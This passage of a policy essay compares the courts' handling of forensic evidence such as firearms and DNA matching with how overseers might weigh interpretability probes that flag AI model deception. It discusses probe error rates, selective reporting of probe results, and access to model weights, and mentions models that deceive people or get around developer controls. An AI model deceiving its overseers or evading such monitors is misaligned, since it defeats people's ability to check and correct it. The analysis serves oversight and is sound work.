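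Examiners also defend their use of judgement. Cullen agreed with them that doctors rely on judgement too, and that almost every profession has a financial interest in its own methods. This is a good answer to anyone who would exclude a method merely because it is subjective, but it doesn't help establish how accurate the method is.

A better reply is that the profession did what its critics asked. After 2016, researchers ran several studies in which, as in real cases, the right match might not be among the items supplied. One, published in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, found a false match rate of 0.56%. These studies are progress, and they make it hard to argue that examiners are just guessing. But they can't show how examiners perform when they don't know they are being tested.

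Another defence of firearms identification, that nobody had documented a case in which a wrong identification helped to convict a defendant, has not lasted. A federal judge in California made this observation in 2007, when Anthony Hinton was on death row in Alabama. A state examiner had matched six bullets to a revolver from his house. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 2014 because his lawyer had failed to find a competent firearms expert, and he was later exonerated after about thirty years in prison.

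### Limiting the words instead of excluding the expert

Judges who doubt firearms evidence usually let the examiner testify but restrict the conclusion. These rulings run roughly from the most permissive to the strictest:

| Ruling | The most an examiner may say |
|---|---|
| *Green*, federal court in Massachusetts, 2005 | The cartridge cases match this gun, but not "to the exclusion of all other guns" |
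| *Graham*, federal court in Virginia, 2024 | This gun is the source, but not with certainty |
| *Abruquah*, Maryland's highest court, 2023 | The marks are consistent or inconsistent with this gun |
| *Tibbs*, Washington, D.C. trial court, 2019 | This gun cannot be excluded as the source |
| *Ross*, New York trial court, 2020 | The marks fit a particular type of gun |
| *Winfield*, Illinois trial court, 2023 | Nothing |

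Among the stricter rulings, *Abruquah v. State* carries the most weight because it binds every trial judge in Maryland. An examiner had told the jury that a bullet came from Kobina Abruquah's revolver. The court held, by four votes to three, that the studies did not support such an unqualified statement, and ordered a new trial.

In *Winfield*, the judge held a long hearing and valued the evidence at a "big zero". A year later, Cullen, evidently unaware of the case, wrote that to his knowledge no court had ever excluded such testimony entirely.

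Cullen was more careful than many of his predecessors. He acknowledged that precedent did not oblige him to admit the evidence, worked through all five *Daubert* factors, and found that the lack of objective standards counted against the prosecution. But he declined to look closely at the statistics, reasoning that judges should not become "amateur scientists", Rehnquist's phrase for what the *Daubert* majority required of them.

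He also treated studies that Graham's lawyers had not specifically challenged as "conceded as accurate". The prosecution has to prove reliability, so this moved some of the burden to the defence.

The prosecutors had proposed the limits he imposed on Hollenbeck, taking them from the Justice Department's own guidelines. She could not claim to be infallible or certain, but she could still call the Glock the source. Jurors are unlikely to understand the difference between a "source identification" and a "match". Capra, the law professor who helped draft the current Rule 702, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that people explained it to him at four meetings and he never understood it.

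Stronger limits may have more effect. In an experiment with mock jurors, Garrett, Scurich and William Crozier found that the phrase "cannot exclude" influenced verdicts. But Garrett, Scurich and Tucker doubt that changing the wording tells jurors enough about how often examiners are wrong.

### The 2023 amendment and the two versions of Rule 707

Capra's account of the amendment begins with a 2016 phone call from Eric Lander, who co-chaired the President's council. Lander wanted the committee that drafts the evidence rules to publish standards for forensic evidence. When Capra explained that the committee could publish notes only alongside a rule change, Lander asked whether it could "change a comma".

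Capra then drafted a special rule for forensic experts, numbered 707. Prosecutors, or anyone else offering a forensic examination, would have had to prove three things beyond the ordinary requirements:

- that suitable studies had shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate;
- that the examiner had demonstrated an ability to apply it, and had done so reliably;
- that the examiner stated accurately, on the basis of adequate evidence, what a match meant.

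The committee rejected the draft because it overlapped with Rule 702, nobody had a clear definition of "forensic", and it did not cover other doubtful kinds of expertise. Capra adds that singling out forensics would have looked bad, given the institutional interests of the profession and the Justice Department.

He next proposed forbidding all experts from overstating their conclusions. His review of reported federal criminal cases had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of them. The Justice Department opposed the ban, arguing that its own guidelines would deal with the problem. Groups representing plaintiffs and defendants in civil cases also objected because they feared endless arguments over an expert's choice of words.

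The Justice Department usually gets its way on amendments to the evidence rules. According to Capra, only one has passed over its objection since 1996. Repeat players can therefore influence the rules that apply to everyone else, as well as choose which cases to fight.

The compromise that took effect in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not". It also requires that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of the method, so judges must check whether the conclusion goes further than the method allows. The committee singled out forensic experts in its note, writing that they should not claim complete certainty if their method is subjective and that judges should obtain an error rate where possible.

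The amendment made a small difference in *Graham*. Cullen cited it as a reason to impose the Justice Department's guidelines on Hollenbeck, who worked for a state laboratory. Capra had warned that state examiners often testify in federal cases without being bound by those guidelines, and that defendants can't enforce them. A court order solves both problems, but only in that case.

Other rulings since the amendment have been mixed. The Ninth Circuit required a hearing on STRmix in 2024, while in 2026 the Third Circuit left the shortage of independent studies of TrueAllele to be raised on cross-examination. A few decisions can't show whether criminal courts as a whole have become stricter, and the counts by Garrett, Scurich and Tucker stop in 2022.

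In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, a different proposal from the earlier one with that number, and took public comments until February 2026. The draft would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to a machine's output when a party offers it without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. It is not yet in force and, on the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

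The new draft would stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by presenting a program's output without calling anyone to explain it. It would not have affected *Puloka*, a state case in which the defence did call a witness. It also repeats Rule 702's general test without the specific requirement for studies that Capra had wanted for forensic experts, so judges could still accept precedent or a developer's credentials in place of test results.

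## When a stricter standard for one side is justified

A judge can be stricter with one side's experts without being unfair, but needs a reason that is true and that supports being stricter with that side rather than the other. A standard is uneven only if nobody can justify the difference.

Dwyer describes a belief that may lie behind many rulings. Judges expect experts in civil cases, especially plaintiffs' experts, to be biased, but may see prosecution experts as impartial servants of the state. If that were accurate, some leniency towards prosecutors would make sense. But an impartial examiner can still use an untested method, and the case of the Washington, D.C. laboratory that lost its accreditation suggests that government laboratories aren't always impartial.

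### Wrongful convictions and the right to a defence

A better reason for treating civil and criminal cases differently is that some mistakes do more harm than others. In 1967, a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt, but state law required only that it be more likely than not. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding and held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt when a child is charged with a crime, as it does for adults.

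Justice John Harlan explained the reasoning in a separate opinion. Courts will always make some mistakes, but the standard of proof affects which kind they make more often. If they demand more proof, they convict fewer innocent people and free more guilty ones. In an ordinary dispute over money, Harlan wrote, a wrong verdict for the plaintiff is generally no worse than one for the defendant, so "more likely than not" is a sensible test. In a criminal case, convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

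Harlan was writing about verdicts, not about which experts a jury may hear. Jurors can apply the high standard for a guilty verdict only to the evidence they hear. If an examiner wrongly tells them that a match is certain, they may convict without feeling any doubt. Extra strictness about experts can guard against that error, so it does not merely repeat the protection that the verdict standard already gives defendants.

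Risinger therefore thinks that judges should demand more reliable experts where the standard of proof is higher, and should be strictest of all with prosecutors. Dwyer, more cautiously, argues that admissibility should not normally depend on the kind of case, though prosecutors should perhaps carry a heavier burden than defendants. She also points out that legal systems don't always match their evidence rules to what is at stake. When she wrote, people who lost before Britain's Asylum and Immigration Tribunal could face deportation, and possibly torture or execution, yet the tribunal's only test for admitting evidence was relevance.

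Defendants also have a constitutional right to present a defence. A Mississippi jury convicted Leon Chambers of murder although another man, McDonald, had signed and later withdrawn a sworn confession. McDonald had also told three friends that he was the killer. The trial judge did not let Chambers's lawyers cross-examine McDonald, because they had called him as a witness and state law treated a party as vouching for its own witnesses. The judge also refused to let the friends repeat what McDonald had told them, because it was hearsay.

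In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction and held that judges may not apply the hearsay rule "mechanistically" to keep out trustworthy evidence that is critical to the defence. *Chambers* can thus help a defendant introduce evidence that the ordinary rules would exclude.

The decision is less helpful to a defendant whose expert is unreliable. The Court relied on strong signs that McDonald's confessions were genuine. He had made them spontaneously to close friends, other evidence supported them, and he was in court to answer questions. The Court added that defendants, like prosecutors, must follow rules designed to ensure reliability. *Chambers* is therefore most useful to a defendant with sound evidence that judges are unused to admitting. Psychologists' testimony about eyewitness mistakes is a plausible example. Defendants offer nearly all of it,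 and judges have often excluded it, although Seaman describes the underlying research as relatively robust.

Both arguments support being stricter with prosecutors than with criminal defendants, the opposite of the pattern Risinger and others reported. Harlan's reasoning also doesn't support being stricter with injured plaintiffs than with the companies they sue, because he regarded mistakes in either direction as equally serious in such suits.

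### One standard or several

The simplest alternative is to apply one standard to everybody. The main argument for it is that a method's accuracy doesn't depend on who is paying for it. A handwriting examiner who is wrong one time in ten for a plaintiff will be wrong about as often for a prosecutor, if the documents are equally difficult. A single standard is also easier to check, because nobody has to decide whether a difference between two rulings was justified.

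In 2005, after a long campaign by supporters of tort reform, Georgia's legislature openly chose two standards by adopting Daubert for civil cases only. For criminal cases, the statute still provided that expert opinions "shall always be admissible", although the state's courts did require some proof that a scientific technique worked. In *Mason v. Home Depot* (2008), Georgia's highest court upheld the split, reasoning that the parties to a civil case are not in the same position as those in a prosecution. Justice Hunstein dissented because she saw no rational reason to test evidence less rigorously when it threatened someone's life or liberty than when it affected "mere property".

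Seaman defended the Georgia approach. She agreed that prosecutors would ideally face the strictest test, but thought this was "never going to happen". In her view, judges who admit untested forensic evidence under *Daubert* mislead jurors into thinking that it has passed a scientific test. She compared this to a flimsy guardrail, which encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. If the law openly set a lower standard, judges could tell jurors that the evidence was not science, and defendants could call their own experts under the same lenient rule.

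A federal judge in New York had tried something similar in 1995. He concluded that handwriting comparison would fail the Daubert test, so he classed it as a practical skill instead and planned to tell the jury that it was one. *Kumho Tire* ended that approach in federal courts four years later by extending judges' gatekeeping duty to every kind of expert.

Following Seaman's proposal would be more honest than pretending to apply a strict test, but it would help defendants only if jurors took the warning seriously. Her pessimism about judges also looks somewhat less justified now that Maryland's highest court has restricted firearms testimony and an Illinois judge has excluded it. Georgia itself extended the Daubert standard to criminal cases in 2022.

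Sanders (2010), in *Applying Daubert Inconsistently?*, also rejects a single standard, but for a different reason. Scientists can wait for better evidence, whereas courts have to decide each case with what is available. He thinks judges are therefore sensible to demand more when more scientific evidence is available. Judges are strict about whether a chemical can cause a disease, which may have been studied extensively. There is usually much less evidence on whether it caused a particular plaintiff's disease, and Sanders found judges nearly as lenient on that question as they are with forensic examiners. He also found that they are at least as strict about DNA evidence as about whether a chemical can cause a disease.

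If Sanders is right, some of the gap between civil and criminal cases arises because they involve questions on which different amounts of scientific evidence are available. This is a good reason for a difference, but it doesn't explain the gap in handwriting rulings, because much the same research was available in both kinds of case.

Sanders accepts that his approach has a serious weakness, because if judges ask only for the best evidence that exists today, a profession that never tests its methods will go on facing a low standard. He therefore wants judges to consider what evidence could exist in a few years. Courts are the main market for forensic science, and many examiners work for the state, so rulings could influence what research examiners do. A judge could admit a fingerprint examiner's testimony now, but warn that in two or three years examiners should bring results from serious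 proficiency tests or explain why they can't. Sanders knew of no court that had done this.

He doubts that the same warning would achieve much in lawsuits over chemicals. Researchers can give fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose true source they know and count the mistakes. They usually can't do this with doctors who say what made a plaintiff ill, because nobody knows the right answer. It is therefore fair to demand more testing from fingerprint examiners than from these doctors.

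### Weighing the cost of each mistake

Harlan's idea that some mistakes are worse than others can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it when it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it when it is true. Someone who accepts the claim faces an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Someone who rejects it faces an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is the better choice when

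(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a mistaken verdict is equally bad for either side, the threshold of proof is a probability of 0.5, which matches the "more likely than not" test for civil verdicts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968, and Harlan cited him in *Winship*. According to Koppl (2018), the rule is to convict only if the expected harm of acquitting is greater than the expected benefit.

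The ten-to-one ratio is traditional rather than measured. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) warns against taking it too literally and mentions other proposals. Voltaire preferred acquitting two guilty people to condemning one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin was willing to let a hundred go free. If these ratios represent how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, they imply probability thresholds for conviction of about 0.67 and 0.99. So people who agree that wrongful convictions are worse can still disagree widely about how much proof to require.

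An overseer can apply the same rule to claims about an AI model when deciding whether a developer may release it. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one. To accept the claim that the model is safe, the overseer needs a probability above 20/21, or about 0.95. The threshold for accepting the claim that it is dangerous is only 1/21, or about 0.05, because wrongly rejecting that claim would be the worse error.

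An overseer who releases a model only if it is at least about 95% likely to be safe, and holds it back if it is more than about 5% likely to be dangerous, is applying one rule, though it may look like a double standard. A model that is 95% likely to be safe is 5% likely to be dangerous, so the overseer reaches the same decision whichever side makes the argument.

Accepting a risk claim at 5% means acting as if the model might be dangerous, without necessarily believing that it is. If an overseer held back 100 models that each had a 6% chance of being dangerous, about 94 of them would be safe. If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, this is still the better policy, since releasing all 100 would mean releasing about six dangerous models, which would do as much harm as holding back 120 safe ones. The calculation also assumes that the overseer can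 only release a model fully or hold it back. A limited release could reduce the harm from both mistakes.

These thresholds set how probable a claim must be before the overseer acts on it. They don't change how often a probe is wrong, so a lower threshold doesn't justify careless testing.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The 20-to-1 ratio is only an illustration, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how the harms compare. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors proposed a programme for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy in 2024 and developed it in the journal *Science* in 2025. They want scientific evidence to guide regulation and want governments to help produce more of it. Opponents of regulation also appeal to evidence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, published an essay called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential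 Angst*.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to demanding too much evidence before governments act. They argue that a high bar leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used similar demands to delay regulation. In their view, the first AI rules should help people find and study the risks.

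Both groups of researchers want policies that generate evidence, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, not only harms that have already happened. The harder disagreement is over what to do before the evidence arrives, which depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks unnecessary regulation is as harmful as a missed danger should act on a risk claim only if it is more likely than not to be true. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 20 times worse should act at a probability of 5%. More accurate probes won't settle which of them is right about the relative harms.

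An overseer is not applying an uneven standard if they are stricter with safety claims because of a stated estimate of how many times worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. This holds even if critics think the estimate is wrong, since they can see it and dispute it.

### One probe, two claims

Even if both mistakes cost the same, a probe may provide better evidence for one claim than for the other. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of deceptive answers, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it leaves 95% of honest answers unflagged. Suppose too that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers:

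| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers are deceptive, so about 15% of alarms are correct, even though the probe classifies about 95% of all answers correctly. Honest answers are so common that a 5% error rate on them produces more alarms than the deceptive answers do.

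The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that an answer is deceptive from 1% to 15%. If acting on a deceptive answer is 20 times as bad as holding up an honest one, the overseer should hold every flagged answer for review, even though most will be honest. But the alarm doesn't justify telling the public that the model lied.

Odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, show the strength of a reading more clearly. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by the share of deceptive answers flagged (0.90) divided by the share of honest answers flagged (0.05), which is 18. Silence multiplies them by the same ratio for unflagged answers, 0.10/0.95, or 1/9.5. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios, and Kaplow (2013) notes in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that they are much more familiar in medicine than in law.

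With this probe, an alarm is therefore stronger evidence of deception than silence is of honesty. Suppose the overseer initially thinks an answer is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An alarm raises the chance of deception to about 95%. Silence lowers it only to about 9.5%, which is too high if the overseer requires less than 5%. The overseer would accept the critic's claim of deception after an alarm but not the developer's claim of honesty after silence, even though it uses the same probe and cost ratio for both.

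Other probes favour the other side:

| Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by | Silence divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | about 2 |
| 99% | 20% | about 5 | 80 |

A developer could reasonably rely on the absence of an alarm from the probe in the last row, and a critic could reasonably rely on an alarm from the probe in the middle row. An overseer who ruled each probe either "reliable" or "unreliable" would miss this difference.

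The two claims also depend on different error rates. Suppose the first probe actually misses 60% of deceptive answers, which its builders didn't detect because they tested it only on lies they had told the model to tell. The absence of an alarm then divides the odds of deception by only about 1.6, so it is almost worthless as evidence of safety. An alarm still multiplies the odds by 8. If instead the probe wrongly flags 20% of honest answers in ordinary use, an alarm multiplies the odds by only 4.5, while the absence of one still divides them by 8.

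An overseer should therefore ask both sides how often the probe misses deception, how often it flags honest answers, and whether anyone measured those rates on material like the answers in dispute. A developer who argues that an answer is honest because the probe didn't flag it needs especially good evidence about missed deception. A critic who argues that an answer is deceptive because the probe flagged it needs especially good evidence about false alarms. If only one side has the evidence it needs, the overseer can fairly accept that side's claim and reject the other's.

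## Who offers, contests and judges interpretability evidence

Measuring how often a probe misses deception or flags honest answers requires the model's activations. For the most capable commercial models, usually only the developer has them. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, stay on the company's servers, and the activations exist only while the model is running. Customers can only send and receive text, so an outsider needs the company's help to run a probe that the company could run on its own.

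Defendants in DNA cases are sometimes better able to test the evidence than critics of a developer's probe are. Anderson's lawyers never got TrueAllele's source code, but they could run the program themselves. Critics of a probe often have neither the probe nor any activations to apply it to.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers and publish some of what they find. Universities and non-profit groups publish too, mostly about models whose weights anyone can download.

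### What open weights let outsiders check

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can record its activations. An outsider can then:

- rerun a published probe on the original questions and see whether the error rates come out the same;
- try the probe on everyday material;
- alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model behaves differently, which helps to show whether the probe has found something the model uses;
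- train a copy of the model to deceive in a known way and count how often the probe notices.

These checks are limited because a probe's weights *w* are fitted to one model's activations. Another model represents things differently, often with activations of a different length, so the same probe may not run on it. Outsiders can test a method for building probes on open models, but they can't check the reading that a company reports from a closed one. If the method fails on several open models, that is a good reason to doubt it elsewhere, but it could work on all of them and still fail on the closed model.

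Open weights also affect who gets criticised. A developer that keeps its weights private will face fewer risk claims based on its models' internals, whether or not those models are safer.

### Who decides

Company leaders decide whether to release a model unless a government stops them. Several other bodies may weigh the evidence, but they have less access or less authority.

| Body | How it gets evidence | What it can do with it |
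|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | From its own staff, who can see weights and activations | Release, delay or change the model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department | By testing models that companies submit | Report to the government |
| UK AI Security Institute | By testing models under agreements with developers | Advise developers and the government |
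| Outside auditors | Through whatever access their contract allows | Report to the company that hired them |
| EU AI Office | By demanding documents and access to the model | Seek fines or restrictions on the model in the EU |

The American tests are formally voluntary. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before public release under the framework described in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). They may have less choice in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

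A company can give a government tester early access to a model and let the tester ask it unlimited questions, yet withhold the activations needed to run a probe. The EU has a stronger legal position because its AI Act allows the AI Office to request access through a model's interface or by other technical means, including its source code. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the EU reworked the Act to cover generative models after ChatGPT appeared.

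In the United States, outside auditors are about to become more important. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026), it calls on companies to put their own safety controls in place and then submit them to internal and independent outside review. The accord had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies have since accepted:

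| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

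These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had already criticized AI safety claims for depending entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. Many financial auditors do careful work even though the companies they audit pay them, but a company that finds one auditor too demanding can look for another.

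### Three bills and no test for evidence

Three proposals are before Congress, though none is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations for assessments.

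None of the White House commitments includes a reliability test for technical evidence. Celeste Maloy, one of SAFE AI's sponsors, promises "an outside set of eyes to check their work" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the announcement doesn't explain what would make a company's evidence good enough. Under SAFE AI the government would write the safety standards, so officials could add a reliability test later.

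FRONTIER's supporters see its flexibility as a strength. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomes its lack of detailed technical standards because capabilities and good practice will change. This is a fair argument against writing today's probes into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring people to report error rates, which makes sense for any method.

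The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version's benchmark, verifiers would ask whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The benchmark covers how much risk is acceptable but does not specify how well anyone must have measured that risk.

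For example, suppose releasing a model would bring 10 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A verifier starts with an estimate of 4%, then learns that a probe for dangerous behaviour did not flag the model. If the probe misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, this result lowers the estimate to about 0.9%, and the model passes. If the probe instead misses 60% of dangerous models, the estimate falls only to about 2.6%, and the model fails. Two verifiers could therefore apply the same benchmark and reach opposite decisions because one trusted a laboratory figure for the probe's miss rate and the other did not.

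The July version would have given verifiers access at any time to a company's unredacted materials, records and assessments. The summary doesn't mention weights or activations, so a verifier might be able to read a company's report on a probe but not rerun the probe.

The bill would also have required developers' safety frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry methods, among other methods. As under the old *Frye* test, a method could qualify simply because developers already use it. However, the bill gave officials 180 days to write rules on licensing verifiers, and they could have included a proper reliability test in those rules.

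State laws offer little more. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Europe has something closer to a reliability test in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it promise that their safety evaluations will be valid and reproducible. The code is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. It covers developers' own evaluations, and outside critics make no such promise, so on paper developers face a stricter standard than critics do.

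### The developer as prosecutor

A developer that presents interpretability evidence for a safety claim has a lot in common with a prosecutor. The evidence comes from its own laboratory, as a bullet comparison often comes from a police laboratory. The developer makes similar claims every time it releases a model, and hardly anyone is in a position to object.

If the resemblance holds, overseers will accept many safety claims without asking for error rates measured in ordinary use. When they give reasons, they will say that they accepted the method before, that other laboratories use it, or that the researchers are distinguished. Most of these claims will succeed because nobody contests them.

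A developer can also choose which results to present. Suppose it builds ten probes, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If the model is dangerous, there is still an 89% chance that at least one probe fails to flag it. An overseer who sees only that probe's result, and doesn't know about the others, will divide the odds of danger by 4.75. If the developer would have reported any probe that didn't flag the model, the overseer should divide the odds by only about 1.1.

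A developer could do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Its researchers might assume that a probe's alarms are false and keep adjusting the probe until the alarms stop.

### The developer as civil defendant

When an outside researcher claims that a model is dangerous, the developer is more like a company facing a lawsuit over a drug. It can hire experts to attack the claim. It may argue that the researcher tested an old version, used a different model or never measured false alarms in ordinary use.

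Those objections will often be correct. But the critic may have used a different model because the developer wouldn't allow access to the one in dispute, in which case the developer benefits from a gap in the evidence that it created. A civil plaintiff can at least ask a judge to order the other side to hand over documents, but most AI critics have no equivalent.

If this comparison holds, risk claims will attract more objections than safety claims, and overseers will reject many risk claims because they weren't tested on the model in use. The number of objections may matter more than their success rate. In Cooper's sample of federal civil cases, judges excluded more plaintiffs' experts than defendants' experts, mainly because defendants filed more requests to exclude.

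Both comparisons predict an advantage for developers, but they shouldn't count as separate reasons to expect one, because both depend on developers having more access and more money. The overseer's records would differ, though. They will contain many safety claims that nobody questioned if developers are like prosecutors, or many risk claims that the overseer rejected after someone questioned them if developers are like civil defendants.

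### Who loses when the evidence is weak

The comparison with civil defendants assumes that the critic has to prove something. Whether that is true depends on the law.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. If the main evidence was a probe's alarm and the hearing officer found the probe unreliable, the order would probably fall. The Secretary would be in much the same position as a plaintiff whose expert has been excluded.

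Under a licence like the one MONITOR proposes, a developer needs approval to release a model. If officials find the developer's probe unreliable and the developer has no other good evidence of safety, the model should stay unreleased. The same strict reliability test would therefore tend to help developers under FRONTIER's emergency powers and hurt them under MONITOR.

Deadlines can shift the burden as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed federal framework, which would make developers submit their models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline, so an overworked agency would in effect accept safety claims it had not finished checking.

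Developers are trying to influence these choices. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

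Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The Justice Department's influence over the federal evidence rules is a close parallel, since the department is often a litigant and it too helps write the rules for its own evidence.

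### Why critics might have the advantage

Critics seem to have influence too. AI safety advocates attacked the draft, and within four days of Politico's report Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Consumer, democracy and AI safety advocacy groups have also jointly lobbied the Senate for mandatory independent audits.

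Some critics are repeat players. A research group that examines every major model can reuse its tools, learn which arguments persuade officials and choose which findings to publicise. Alarming results are also more likely than reassuring ones to make the news.

This creates the same selection problem in reverse. If a critic tries the ten probes from the earlier example on a safe model, there is a 40% chance that at least one raises a false alarm. An alarm from a single probe chosen in advance multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 16, but an alarm multiplies those odds by only about 2.5 if the critic would have publicised one from any of the ten.

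Officials may lean towards caution to avoid blame. If they approve a model that later causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, whereas the public may never learn what it lost if they hold back a safe one. They could therefore accept weak evidence of risk while demanding excellent evidence of safety. Fear of blame could not justify that difference in the way a stated estimate of the harms could.

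The people who run AI companies don't always argue for faster release either. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites their statement to support a bill that would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems can improve themselves.

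Developers probably have a larger advantage with closed models, because critics can't get the activations through publicity and have no interpretability evidence to publicise without them. The two sides are much more equal with open models. The advantage may also depend on the setting, with critics doing better in the press and developers doing better in release decisions, which their own leaders usually make.

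### Where AI oversight differs from a court

AI overseers have no jury to protect, so the person who checks whether a probe is reliable may also decide what to do about the model. That person can give a doubtful result a little weight rather than having to admit or exclude it. This flexibility is an advantage, but it would make an uneven standard harder to detect. Researchers can count the experts that courts exclude, but would find it much harder to show that an auditor gave one side's probe slightly too much weight.

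Often no opponent contests interpretability evidence either. Unlike a judge, who can wait for an objection, an auditor is supposed to look for problems unprompted, so one with good access and independence could correct the failure that Neufeld blames on underfunded defence lawyers. But an auditor who only reads what the company supplies would be worse than a court, because no other side would point out what was missing.

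Earlier decisions do not bind auditors, whereas Judge Gertner felt bound by precedent to admit a bullet comparison she doubted. Following precedent would also make less sense for auditors. Fingerprint examiners can reasonably assume that next year's fingerprints will be like this year's, but a developer has to refit its probes for each new model, and the old error rates may no longer hold. Auditors could still fall into the habit of approving whatever they approved last time, particularly if the law requires them to look for widely accepted methods.

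Developers also publish unfavorable findings about their own models, including experiments in which the models deceived people, whereas police laboratories rarely publicize their mistakes. A company that publishes such findings gives up some of the advantage that the comparison with prosecutors assumes, so its safety claims deserve somewhat more trust.

But under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused. Most developers have no similar duty and largely choose which internal findings to release. The July version of FRONTIER would have required developers to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty did not cover deception during a planned evaluation, when researchers are most likely to be running a probe. Large developers would also have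 had to report catastrophic risks from their models, but they would have been the first to judge whether a probe's alarm amounted to one.

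## How interpretability evidence for safety and for danger has been judged so far

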